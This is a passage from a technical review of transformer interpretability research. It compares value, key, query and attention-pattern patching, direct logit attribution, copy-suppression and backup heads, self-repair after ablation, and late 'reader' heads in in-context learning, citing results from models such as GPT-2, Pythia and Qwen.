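| names swapped | 0.1, 0.9 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

The head, the facts and the answers are the same in both rows. The first donor puts new content in the place the head already reads, so only the value patch works. The second leaves the cities where they were and changes the order of the names, so only the pattern patch works. A study that used only the first kind of pair would find that values carry everything. (Swapping both names and cities merely reverses the recipient's two clauses, and the answer stays "Oslo". Yet either patch alone would change it to "Rome".)

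A third kind of pair changes only the question. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that contain the same eight-entry dictionary, followed by a question about a different entry in each. Because the question comes after the dictionary, the causal mask makes every key and value in the dictionary identical in the two runs. Patching the dictionary's values therefore can't have any effect, however the model uses them.

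A researcher can check for this problem before patching, by measuring how much attention moves between the runs:

m = ½ Σ |Δα_i|

Here m is the share of the attention weight that a pattern patch moves from some tokens to others. The patch can therefore change the head's output z by at most m times the largest distance between any two of the recipient's values. In the example, m is 0 for the first donor and 0.8 for the second. A pattern patch with no effect is informative only if m was large enough for an effect to be possible.

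The counting experiment on Pythia-410M also used a fixed template, with 200 slots for the symbols B and C. In addition to comparisons with different counts, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reports four in which the counts were equal and only the order differed. Order alone changed the logit difference by 0.321 to 1.846, and zeroing the selected heads removed 60% to 84% of that change. A head that attended evenly to all symbols, and read one fixed value for B and another for C, would give the same output for any order. The selected heads must therefore weight positions unequally or read values that depend on the surrounding symbols. Patching patterns and values separately on these pairs would be a good test of the template argument.

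The argument applies less easily to the edited neuron in Qwen3-4B. The text was identical in both runs, and the edit could affect both stored keys and stored values, but the values had about four times the effect of the keys.

### How the softmax damps changes in score

At a fixed attention weight, a head's output changes in proportion to the change in a value, however large that change is. Queries and keys act through the softmax, which responds unevenly. When the score of a token with weight α rises by δ and the other scores stay the same, its weight becomes

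α′ = α e^δ / (1 − α + α e^δ)

Changing the score by δ multiplies the odds α / (1 − α) by e^δ. The table shows the effect of a change of 1.

| Weight before | Score falls by 1 | Score rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| 0.90 | 0.768 | 0.961 |
| 0.50 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.232 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.027 |

When a token's attention weight is 0.99 or 0.01, changing its score by 1 before the softmax moves the weight by at most 0.017. When the weight is 0.5, the same change moves it by 0.23, about 14 times as much. So if a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to its query and keys barely change the weights, while a change to that token's value passes through almost in full.

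This favours value patches only at tokens the head already attends to. At a token with a weight of 0.01, a value patch passes on 1% of the change. A key patch that raises the token's score by 5 lifts its weight to 0.60, so the token's existing value then contributes substantially to the head's output. When the top tokens have nearly equal scores, a modest change in score can alter which one gets the most weight.

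Damping also depends on how many scores change together. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 Bs and 100 Cs. Raising the score of a single B by 1 increases that token's weight from 0.005 to 0.013, which hardly matters. A new query can raise the scores of all the Bs by 1 at once, which increases their combined weight from 0.5 to 0.73. Patching one key at a time would miss this larger shift.

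Exact patches to queries and keys can have large effects despite the damping. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared gradient estimates with the true effects of patches in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. The gradient estimates missed many large effects, especially those of queries and keys, and many of these patches changed an attention weight substantially. Damping is therefore a weaker explanation for small effects when a study replaces whole queries or keys.

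### What a pattern cannot express

After a pattern patch, the head's output is still a weighted average of the recipient's values. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) notes that this confines the output to the convex hull of the values, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

This sets a ceiling that a researcher can compute in advance by measuring how far each of the recipient's values points along the direction in the head's output that raises the logit difference. If these measurements all lie between −1 and +1, no attention pattern can make the head contribute +3. Patching in a donor value can, because it adds new content. In the example above, a pattern patch can move the answer from "Oslo" to "Rome", but it can't produce "Paris" if none of the recipient's values contains information about Paris.

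*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) derives two further limits from the same fact. The output can't be longer than the longest value, and changing a head's scores can't switch it off unless one of the available values is near zero. Averaging also reduces the differences between the values it combines. A sharply focused head avoids most of that loss because its output is close to a single value. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves that the gap between the output and that value shrinks exponentially as the softmax sharpens. A pattern patch on such a head in effect replaces one of the recipient's values with another.

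These limits apply to a single head's output and its direct effect. *Settling* (2026) warns against extending them to whole transformers, because later nonlinear layers can turn an average of values into something that none of the original values contained. A pattern patch in an early layer can also change what later heads read.

This account fits the tasks in which queries and keys carried the information, because the context already contained every candidate answer. When Wu and colleagues patched attention patterns between different graphs, the recipient's links limited the possible answers. Patching had a much larger effect when both runs used the same graph. In one of their small models, patching in the donor's pattern for a single head raised accuracy from 68.3% to 89.4%, close to the 93.8% they reached by patching all four heads in the layer.

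Value patches may also have larger effects because models use more of the dimensions in their value matrices than in their query and key matrices. *Q-First* (2026) tested this in a model of width 1,024 by reducing matrices to rank 48, which limits each one's output to 48 independent directions. It measured the damage in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text. Reducing both the query and key matrices raised this number by 1.92, while reducing the value matrix alone raised it by 4.62. In a model of the same design with only 3% of the recommended training, the value matrix did not strongly use more directions than the query and key matrices, so the difference seems to develop during training.

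Fine-tuning results are consistent with this. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which adjusting only the value matrix often gave better results than adjusting only the query or key matrix. Both findings concern damage or training across a whole dataset, but a value matrix can matter a lot for ordinary text and still carry none of the difference between two particular prompts.

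### Attention weights and the length of values

Differences in the length of value vectors are one reason why researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector after the output matrix has transformed it. In the notation used here, that is

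α_i ‖W_O v_i‖

This is a better guide to how much a token contributes to one run, but the effect of a patch depends on what differs between two runs. A long value vector that is the same in both runs adds nothing to the effect of a value patch. To predict the size of that effect, one would instead compute α_i ‖W_O Δv_i‖, where Δv_i is the difference between the token's values in the two runs.

Long value vectors can also make pattern patches stronger. Moving only 0.05 of the attention weight onto a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 1 to the sum. A change that looks small in a plotted attention pattern can therefore still matter.

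### Freezing attention while copying a whole state

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz separated the two routes on a much larger scale than the studies of single heads. They used six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters and 78 tasks, including subject-verb agreement, the sentiment of film reviews and indirect object identification. At each word in every second layer, they copied the whole residual-stream state from the donor run into the recipient run and measured the change in the logit difference. Then they repeated the patch with all later attention patterns fixed at their original values from the recipient run.

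Freezing the attention patterns left about 90% of the effect, summed over 18,221 combinations of word, layer, task and model. Most of a donor state's effect in these tasks therefore doesn't depend on changing where later heads attend.

That strongly supports values, with two qualifications. Some of the patches were at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. A state there can reach the logits through the residual stream and the multilayer perceptrons without any head moving it, so not all of the 0.90 passes through values. Many of the tasks also swap only a word or two in a fixed sentence, such as "No" for "The", so attention should change little between the prompts, according to the template argument.

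### Learned directions that work through attention

Many studies copy only part of a state. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, trains a direction in the residual stream, usually to make the donor's answer more probable, and transfers only the donor's component along it. If copying a small part of the state changes the answer, researchers often conclude that they have found where the model represents a concept.

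Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these directions with copies of the whole state at the same places. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the 18,221. Freezing the attention patterns also affected it much more:

| Effect | Share that freezing attention removes |
|---|---|
| copying the whole state | 0.10 |
| copying along the learned direction | 0.39 |
| the learned direction's excess over the whole state | 0.58 |
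| the learned direction where the whole state has no significant positive effect | 0.75 |

The last row covers 4,300 places. The learned effects there are mostly small, and their median is 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

It may seem odd that copying part of a state can do more than copying all of it. Suppose the donor's state differs from the recipient's by Δ = (1, 0), and the logit difference responds equally to both coordinates, so its gradient is w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of w · Δ = 1. Copying only the component along a unit vector d has an effect of

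(w · d)(d · Δ)

If d points halfway between Δ and w, copying only the component along d has an effect of 1.21. Copying the whole state also includes the component at a right angle to d, which has an effect of −0.21. The partial copy changes the second coordinate, even though the two runs agree on it. If the output depends only on that coordinate, so that w = (0, 1), copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5.

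The same geometry applies to an attention score. A head's score may depend on a property that is identical in the donor and recipient. Copying the whole state then leaves the score nearly unchanged, but a trained direction can raise it by mixing that property with one that does differ. Because of the softmax, an attention weight of 0.01 grows large only once the score has risen by about ln(1/0.01), or 4.6. Training can find a direction that raises the score this much even when the donor's state doesn't.

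In one test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the input was a film review that says "I cherished it", and the donor was a negative review. At the verb in layer 10, copying the whole state produced 0.09 of the effect of changing the entire input, while patching the learned direction produced 0.86. With attention frozen, the learned direction's effect also fell to 0.09. At the last position, just before the output, a learned direction had 2.98 times the effect of changing the entire input. Freezing attention made no difference there because no attention layer comes after that point. Learned directions can therefore exaggerate an effect whether or not it passes through later attention layers.

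The account of how scores rise has been only partly tested. In the film review, attention to the verb rose mainly in a later layer, not in the first one to read the patched state. Across the models, the calculation was no better than simple measures, such as the size of the change in the state, at predicting where an effect would run through attention. Freezing attention removed a median of 57% to 72% of the learned effect, depending on the model, for words like "ever" that need a negative such as "no" and for sentences with displaced phrases, but 16% to 26% for subject-verb agreement.

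Training appears to cause most of the excess. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state, rather than to maximise the donor's answer, its effect stayed close to that target. An untrained direction, the average difference between two classes of input, also came close to the target on most tasks.

This weakens two kinds of claim. First, a larger effect from a learned direction doesn't show that the direction isolates a concept more cleanly. In the published scores of CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as copying the whole state, and on this evidence that lead is largely due to its training objective. Second, a learned effect that disappears when attention is frozen doesn't show that the model normally uses attention to convey the concept, because training may have found a route that the model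 doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that any learned result be reported with the effect of the whole state at the same place and the learned effect with attention frozen. They leave open whether an unused route is a false finding or a real capacity of the model.

The linear maps that Wu and colleagues used to control looped models were also trained for their effect. Their pattern patches show that the altered state works through attention, but not that the unaltered model selects its steps this way. The figures for DAS don't apply directly to these maps, which alter a state instead of copying part of it from another run. Vectors added to a state can behave differently again. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites an experiment on steering a model's refusals in which freezing all attention scores lowered performance by only 8.83%. This adds to the earlier evidence that such vectors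 act mainly through values.

### Training models with random queries and keys

If attention heads had their effect almost entirely through values, a model might work without learning where to attend. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, using small models based on the Llama design. In one version, they froze the query and key matrices at their random initialization and trained everything else. In a second version, called MixiT, they used a fixed random attention pattern that was the same for every input.

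| Task | Standard model | Random query and key matrices | Fixed random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text, log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Looking up one of up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Several lookups in a row | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
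| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |

The model with random query and key matrices did nearly as well as the standard one on most tasks. It could still learn where to attend, because queries and keys also depend on the residual stream, and the model could learn to write vectors there that suited its random matrices. Dong and colleagues found a working induction head in this model. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), which also trains with frozen attention matrices, likewise notes that fixed matrices do not imply fixed attention patterns. Patching the queries of such a model could therefore still have a large effect.

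Fixing the attention pattern is the stricter test, and lookup fails it because the right entry can be anywhere in the list, so the model has to attend to different places for different inputs. Addition and bracket checking still work with a fixed pattern. Their inputs have a fixed length, so the model can learn what to do with each position without choosing among them. Sentiment classification also still works, probably because words from anywhere in a review can contribute to the judgement. These results agree with the template argument that a model needs a flexible pattern when the location of the relevant information varies.

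When the models had to memorise random pairs, in a test hard enough to separate them, the standard model learned 100% of the pairs, the model with random query and key matrices learned 69%, and MixiT learned 67%. Freezing the multilayer perceptrons instead reduced the figure to 19%. Trainable queries and keys therefore help with storage, but the perceptrons matter more.

Earlier experiments froze more of the model. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), a transformer with frozen random attention layers still learned to compare two strings of bits, and it showed a fainter version of the expected attention pattern. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained only the embeddings and the unembedding, and the models solved all four algorithmic tasks, with attention patterns resembling those of induction heads.

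Such models perform poorly when they have many layers. When Dong and colleagues trained only the embeddings and unembedding, accuracy on ten-digit addition fell from 100% with two layers to 23.53% with eight, while MixiT stayed at 100%. They attribute the failure to representations of different tokens becoming too similar in deeper layers. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) also reports that a frozen six-layer random transformer's training loss on a cellular-automaton task stayed at chance for 50,000 steps. Because that experiment froze the values and multilayer perceptrons too, its failure can't be attributed to the queries and keys alone.

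## How a late head's output moves the next-token logits

A head in the last layers affects the prediction mainly through what it adds to the residual stream at the final token. The logits are almost a linear function of that residual stream, so a researcher can calculate how much each head adds to each logit from a single run, without patching. This calculation is called direct logit attribution, and its result can differ widely from how much the prediction would change without the head.

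### The direct contribution of one head

Let r be the residual stream at the last token after the final layer. The model normalises r before computing the logits. Leaving aside constants that the unembedding matrix can absorb, this means dividing r by a number S that is proportional to its length. If u_a and u_b are the unembedding vectors of tokens a and b, then

logit(a) − logit(b) = (u_a − u_b) · r / S

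Because r is the sum of everything written to it, the logit difference is a sum too. A head adds Σ α_i W_O v_i to r, so its direct contribution is

(1/S) Σ α_i (u_a − u_b) · W_O v_i

with S fixed at its value in that run. Each term belongs to one token that the head reads. A term is large only if the head gives the token enough weight and also writes something that favours one candidate over the other.

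In this example, a head attends to three tokens while the model predicts either "Mary" or "John". For simplicity, the residual stream has two entries, with u_Mary = (1, 0), u_John = (0, 1) and S = 2.

| Token read | Weight | W_O v | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Added to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.3 | (4, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| John | 0.1 | (0, 4) | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
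| store | 0.6 | (5, 5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| total | 1.0 | | 2.1 | 1.7 | +0.4 |

"Store" gets the most weight from the head and has the longest vector, but that vector adds equally to both names' logits, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Someone who looked only at the logit of "Mary" would attribute 1.5 of the head's 2.1 to "store".

Many of these contributions cancel when added up over a whole model. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added them up for single neurons and single entries of the heads' z vectors. Across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token summed to a median of seven times the net total. In one model with GPT-2 small's design, 53 components reached 90% of the net total, but reaching 90% of the total of the absolute values took 23,971. Saying that a head supplies some percentage of a logit therefore means little without saying which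 total the percentage refers to.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures only the direct effect of the head's output on the logits. Later heads and multilayer perceptrons also read that output from the residual stream and may amplify it, cancel it or transform it. In Qwen3-4B, for example, most of head 26's advantage over the rest of its layer came from later perceptrons. The formula gives a score near zero to a head whose output favours an answer only after a later perceptron has processed it. It is usually more accurate for late heads because fewer layers follow them.

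The formula also holds S fixed, although removing a head changes the length of r. Suppose the full logit difference in the example is 3, of which the head contributes 0.4. With S fixed at 2, removing the head leaves 2.6. If the removal shortens r so that S falls by 5%, to 1.9, the remaining 2.6 grows to 2.74, and the head seems to have contributed only 0.26, about a third less than the 0.4 given by the formula.

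Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the general formula for a head with no layers after it. They state it for a single logit, but the same algebra applies to a logit difference D:

change in D = (S/S′ − 1) D + (S/S′) Δc

Here S′ is the new value of S, and Δc is the change in the head's direct contribution. The first term rescales the whole logit difference. Because that difference is usually much larger than one head's share of it, even a small change in S can matter.

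### Heads that write an answer in other words

Measuring heads' direct contributions to the logits can reveal heads that tests based on attention patterns miss. Retrieval heads fetch information from a long text. The usual test for them credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and is also the token the model then produces. This works when the model copies its answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the model has to work out the answer from the meaning of the passage. The top head's score on the usual test fell from 0.97 on literal questions to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

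A head can attend strongly to a token without directly raising the logit of the right answer. For example, two imaginary heads might both attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a passage when the right answer is "Yuki". The first gives it an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki". The second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". A score based on attention would select the first head.

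Their own score, LOCOS, starts from the contribution of each token i to the logit of the right answer y:

φ_i = α_i u_y · W_O v_i

LOCOS adds up φ over the passage and subtracts the total for the rest of the text, scaled down to the same number of tokens. It then averages the result over every step at which the model produced a correct answer token. With made-up but typical numbers, a 12-token passage contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Scaled to 12 tokens, 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5. The score uses a single logit instead of a difference, so tokens like "store" in the example above could inflate it. Subtracting the scaled total for the rest of the text removes such contributions if they are about the same throughout.

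A high LOCOS score doesn't show that the head itself does the rewording. Earlier layers may already have written "Yuki" into the residual stream at "Tower", and the head would get the same score if it only copied it from there.

To test the scores, Gema and colleagues disabled the highest-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B and ran it on 800 new questions. They measured ROUGE-L, the share of the right answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer.

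| Basis for choosing the 50 heads | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| no heads disabled | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| attention to the passage, with the same subtraction | 0.148 |
| token matching on literal questions | 0.292 |
| token matching on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| random | 0.358–0.402 (all set sizes) |

Disabling only five heads chosen by LOCOS lowered the score to 0.321, while disabling five chosen by either version of token matching left it slightly above its starting value.

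The method in the third row separates the two changes that LOCOS makes, because it drops the requirement that tokens match but still measures only attention. That change alone lowers ROUGE-L from 0.292 to 0.148, so about half of LOCOS's advantage over token matching doesn't come from measuring what the heads write. Among the other five models, Gema and colleagues found a similar gain from measuring what the heads write in two and little difference in another two. In the fifth, Gemma-3-27B, the attention score did better, lowering ROUGE-L to 0.118 with 20 heads, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Measuring what the heads write seems to make the selection more reliable across models, but it doesn't always improve it.

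The ablation also tests something slightly different from what the score measures. Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with its average over 50 other prompts and left the values and W_O alone. (Their notes on the code describe setting the queries to zero instead.) Either way, the head can no longer adjust its attention to the question. The collapse shows that the model needs these heads to find the passage, but not that it needs the particular contribution that φ measures, since the heads' outputs also reach later layers. A closer test would leave attention unchanged and remove only the part of each head's output that points along u_y.

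Gema and colleagues tested whether disabling any heads that favour the right answer would lower the score, whatever those heads read. They disabled the 50 lowest-ranked heads, whose support for the answer comes mainly from outside the passage, and found almost no effect. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 cut accuracy on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, from 0.55 to 0.08, but left factual recall and arithmetic near their usual level.

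The evidence for LOCOS's ranking of individual heads is weaker. Gema and colleagues patched heads one at a time from a run with the passage into a run without it. Of the ten heads with the largest effects, only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in LOCOS's top ten. The ablation of 50 heads shows only that the heads LOCOS finds matter as a set.

### Heads that write against a token

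A head's direct contribution can also be strongly negative. Wang and colleagues found that two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11), strongly lower the logit of "Mary". Their attention patterns alone would suggest that they help produce the right answer.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love" as the next token. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head therefore needs a query that reflects what the model is about to predict, and an OV circuit that lowers the logit of whatever token the head attends to.

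They tested the head's OV and QK circuits using its weights. When they passed each token in the vocabulary through the OV circuit, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most in 84.7% of cases. For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a model about to predict that token. The best-matching key was the one for the same token in 95.7% of cases. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that simply matches similar vectors might also produce this result. But the match was much weaker when the query represented the token as an input, which suggests that the head responds to predictions in particular.

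McDougall and colleagues then reduced the head to copy suppression alone. For each source token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowered that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5% of source tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and replaced everything else with averages. This version preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. Restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, and restricting only the source tokens preserved 95.2%, so most of the effect that copy suppression doesn't explain is in the head's output.

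This head improves the model's predictions on average, so its negative contributions are not mistakes. Removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in some Pythia models, but they don't know why such heads form. They can't predict how strongly the head will suppress a token in a given context.

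Oskin looked for a similar effect in other models and did not find one. He compared pairs of contexts that ended in the same four tokens but led to different confident predictions. In the context where a token lost, its net contribution was still positive in at least 95% of pairs, but the winner had more support. Removing the eight components that most opposed the losing token made it win in 8% to 26% of pairs, and would have done the same for any other token.

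The two findings are compatible. Head 10.7 reduces the logits of tokens the model already favours, but in the John and Mary task it doesn't reduce them enough to change the top prediction. Oskin also counted each of a head's z entries separately, so a whole head's suppression could be spread over 64 small contributions.

### Self-repair after a head is removed

Removing a head usually lowers the logit by less than the head's direct contribution, so the removal also affects the logit in other ways. In Oskin's model, removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions lowered the target logit by 42%, 50% and 47% of what the formula predicted, respectively.

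Rushing and Nanda call the shortfall self-repair and define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and replacing its output with one from an unrelated text lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is about 0.3. They measured self-repair for individual heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed it, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the prediction even improved when they removed a head that had supported it.

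Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the multilayer perceptron in each layer run in parallel, so only that normalisation follows a last-layer head. These heads still show self-repair. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one such head in Pythia-160M with an unrelated one, S fell on 90.7% of the tokens where the head had mattered most. When they set the output to zero, S fell on all of them. Across models, they estimate that the change in S makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but the fractions vary so much that they treat this as a rough guide.

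Measuring a logit difference helps only partly. Oskin recommends comparing the target's logit with its strongest competitor's, because removing components can raise all the logits together. In GPT-2, the raw logit sometimes moved in the direction opposite to the formula's prediction. But a smaller S also widens the gap between two logits, as in the example where a contribution of 0.4 looked like 0.26. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation fixed during an ablation and not using zeros as replacement values.

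Copy suppression causes a second kind of repair. If a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers in the John and Mary task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the repair by later heads. Neurons can also compensate for a removed head. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda tested one head in layer 30 on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the loss.

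Backup heads work in the opposite way. While the name movers are active, the backup heads attend less to the name that the name movers are copying. Without the name movers, they attend to it more and copy it themselves. Both kinds of response pass through the later heads' queries, which read what the name movers wrote:

| Later head | When name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to the name |
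|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression | attends to it more | lowers its logit |
| Backup | attends to it less | raises its logit |

McDougall and colleagues tested which part of the name movers' output controls the backup heads. Removing the part that points towards "Mary" had little effect on most backup heads, so they must respond to something else in that output. A head's direct contribution measures only the part of its output that favours one token over another, so it doesn't capture this signal.

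Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text, so they probably don't exist to compensate for researchers removing other heads. One possible explanation is that several heads can do the same task, and the first to do it leaves a signal that it has been done. They call the evidence for this preliminary, and add that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in the same way.

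Judging a head's importance requires both its direct contribution to the logits and the effect of ablating it. If the direct contribution is large but ablation has little effect, other components may have compensated. A head with a small direct contribution but a large ablation effect may matter because later components use its output. Ablating a head while holding later heads and the normalisation fixed measures the effect before compensation, which can then be compared with the effect when they are allowed to respond.

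### Moving a head's state into another prompt

Even when removing a head causes damage, what the head contributes remains unclear. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined heads that had passed three common checks: removing the head hurt one task more than others, a simple classifier could read task information from its output, and restoring that output in the same prompt repaired the damage. Quirke then asked whether the same output could carry the computation into a different prompt.

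The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with five families of questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. A transfer test might take a head's output from "Which number is the largest?" and insert it while the model processes "Which number is the smallest?" with the same numbers. If the head's output carries the requested operation, the model should now favour the largest number.

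The controls repeat the patch with other donors, including one that has the same operation as the recipient in a different prompt and one that has the same answer but a different operation. If these donors move the scores as much as the real donor does, the patch has transferred something other than the operation. Quirke also patched prompts with their own output and with random changes of the same size.

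The table shows five of the heads whose output mattered while the model processed the prompt. The last column gives the change in the log probability of the donor's answer.

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired by restoring it in the prompt | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
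| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

Only the first looks like a success, but a donor prompt with the same operation as the recipient raised the score by 1.338, more than the real donor did, so the patch had carried over something general about the donor prompt. None of the eight heads or sets of heads of this kind in Quirke's main comparison transferred the operation cleanly.

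Head 23.12 in Qwen, one of Quirke's heads, fits the description of a late head that supports an answer directly. Restoring it at the answer positions repaired all the damage that its removal did to arithmetic, while restoring it in the prompt repaired only 2%. On a larger set of prompts, removing it made 9.2% of arithmetic answers wrong and did about as much damage to other tasks, mainly questions about times, although the damage had first looked specific to arithmetic. The head seems to help produce the answer without carrying the operation behind it.

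These models may still have a transferable state despite the failures. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per task and without a complete set of confidence intervals. The method worked on Qwen when the prompt left the task open: adding a direction averaged over worked examples raised its success on comparison questions from 26.7% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, as the prompts in the head transfers do. In a small transformer trained for addition and subtraction, a similar edit did override the instruction, but only one of three training runs had formed a state suitable for the test.

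Gandikota and colleagues' query patches did transfer requests between prompts, but they had selected their heads using pairs of prompts. Quirke selected heads by how much damage zeroing them caused, and patched their whole outputs, singly or in sets of up to five. Zeroing a head can cause damage by removing general context or support for the answer, so there was less reason to expect these heads to hold a request that another prompt could use.

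## Late heads as readers and actuators

Quirke's arithmetic head fits the broader actuator-reader picture, in which earlier layers prepare information and late heads read it and turn it into changes in the next-token logits, doing little selection of their own. Several recent studies can test whether late heads do so little selection, and in most of them later heads still select which token to read.

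### Two versions of the picture

In engineering, an actuator is a part that turns a signal into movement. It is not a standard term for attention heads, and its pairing with "reader" has no clear first source. "Reader" is more common, but its meaning varies. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes all heads as reading through their queries and keys and writing through their values and output matrix. Huang and Liu use "reader output" for what a whole attention layer writes after reading stored values. Other researchers call a head a reader only if it attends to a particular kind of text, such as the labels in a prompt.

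The reader-and-actuator picture has two versions. In the single-head version, one late head is both reader and actuator. It reads prepared content through its values, and its output changes the logits. In the split version, earlier components are the actuators that set a state, such as which item a question is about, and late heads are the readers that respond to it. The name movers in GPT-2 small fit the split version, since earlier heads determine which name they attend to.

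The single-head version makes three predictions:

1. A change in earlier layers should enter late heads mainly through their values.
2. Freezing the attention patterns of late heads should therefore cost little.
3. What late heads write should reach the logits directly, without passing through later heads or perceptrons.

If all three hold, the effect of an earlier change on the logit difference between tokens a and b should be close to

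(1/S) Σ α_i (u_a − u_b) · W_O Δv_i

added up over all positions and all late heads. This is the formula for a head's direct contribution, with the change in each value in place of the value itself and with the recipient's attention weights left as they were.

The split version is harder to test because it fits almost any result unless a researcher says in advance which channel the state should use. For example, a state such as "the third item" could enter a late head through its query and change the whole attention pattern. The first two predictions would then fail, even though late heads were still reading a state set by earlier layers.

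### Labelling a sentence from examples

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, changed different parts of a prompt separately, which makes their study the most detailed test. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B, in versions without instruction tuning. Each prompt contains up to twelve labelled sentences in this style:

- "Our train was late again -> bar"
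- "We loved every minute of the concert -> foo"

A new sentence and an arrow follow, and the model has to give the right label. Since "foo" and "bar" have no connection with good or bad experiences, the model can only get the label from the examples. Gao and Gao measured the margin, the log probability of the right label minus that of the other one. A margin of 1 means the right label is 2.7 times as probable as the other.

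According to Gao and Gao, the residual stream at each label token holds both the label and the class of the sentence before it (here, complaint or compliment). About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class there. At the final arrow, about ninety heads in higher layers compare the class of the new sentence with the class stored at each label, and copy the labels whose stored class matches. These higher-layer heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, work like induction heads that match on a class instead of a word.

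Three changes to the prompt alter the right answer, or the evidence for it, and each enters the readers of Qwen3-4B through a different channel:

| Change to the prompt | Fall in the margin | Main channel |
|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar" trade places everywhere | 7.18 | values at the labels |
| one example gets a sentence of the other class | 2.87 | keys at the labels |
| the new sentence is of the other class | 1.33 | queries at the final arrow |

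The rows come from different sets of prompts, so their effect sizes are not comparable. For the first change, patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect. In the eight reader heads that distinguish the classes most sharply, the values lowered the margin by 2.16, while the keys raised it by 0.56.

For the second change, the same eight readers showed the reverse pattern, with their keys lowering the margin by 0.55 and their values raising it by 0.10. Across all of layers 21 to 29, Gao and Gao attribute 2.35 of the 2.87 to the keys, although their table of effects gives the same figure for keys and values together. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08, so the readers respond to the class, not the particular sentence.

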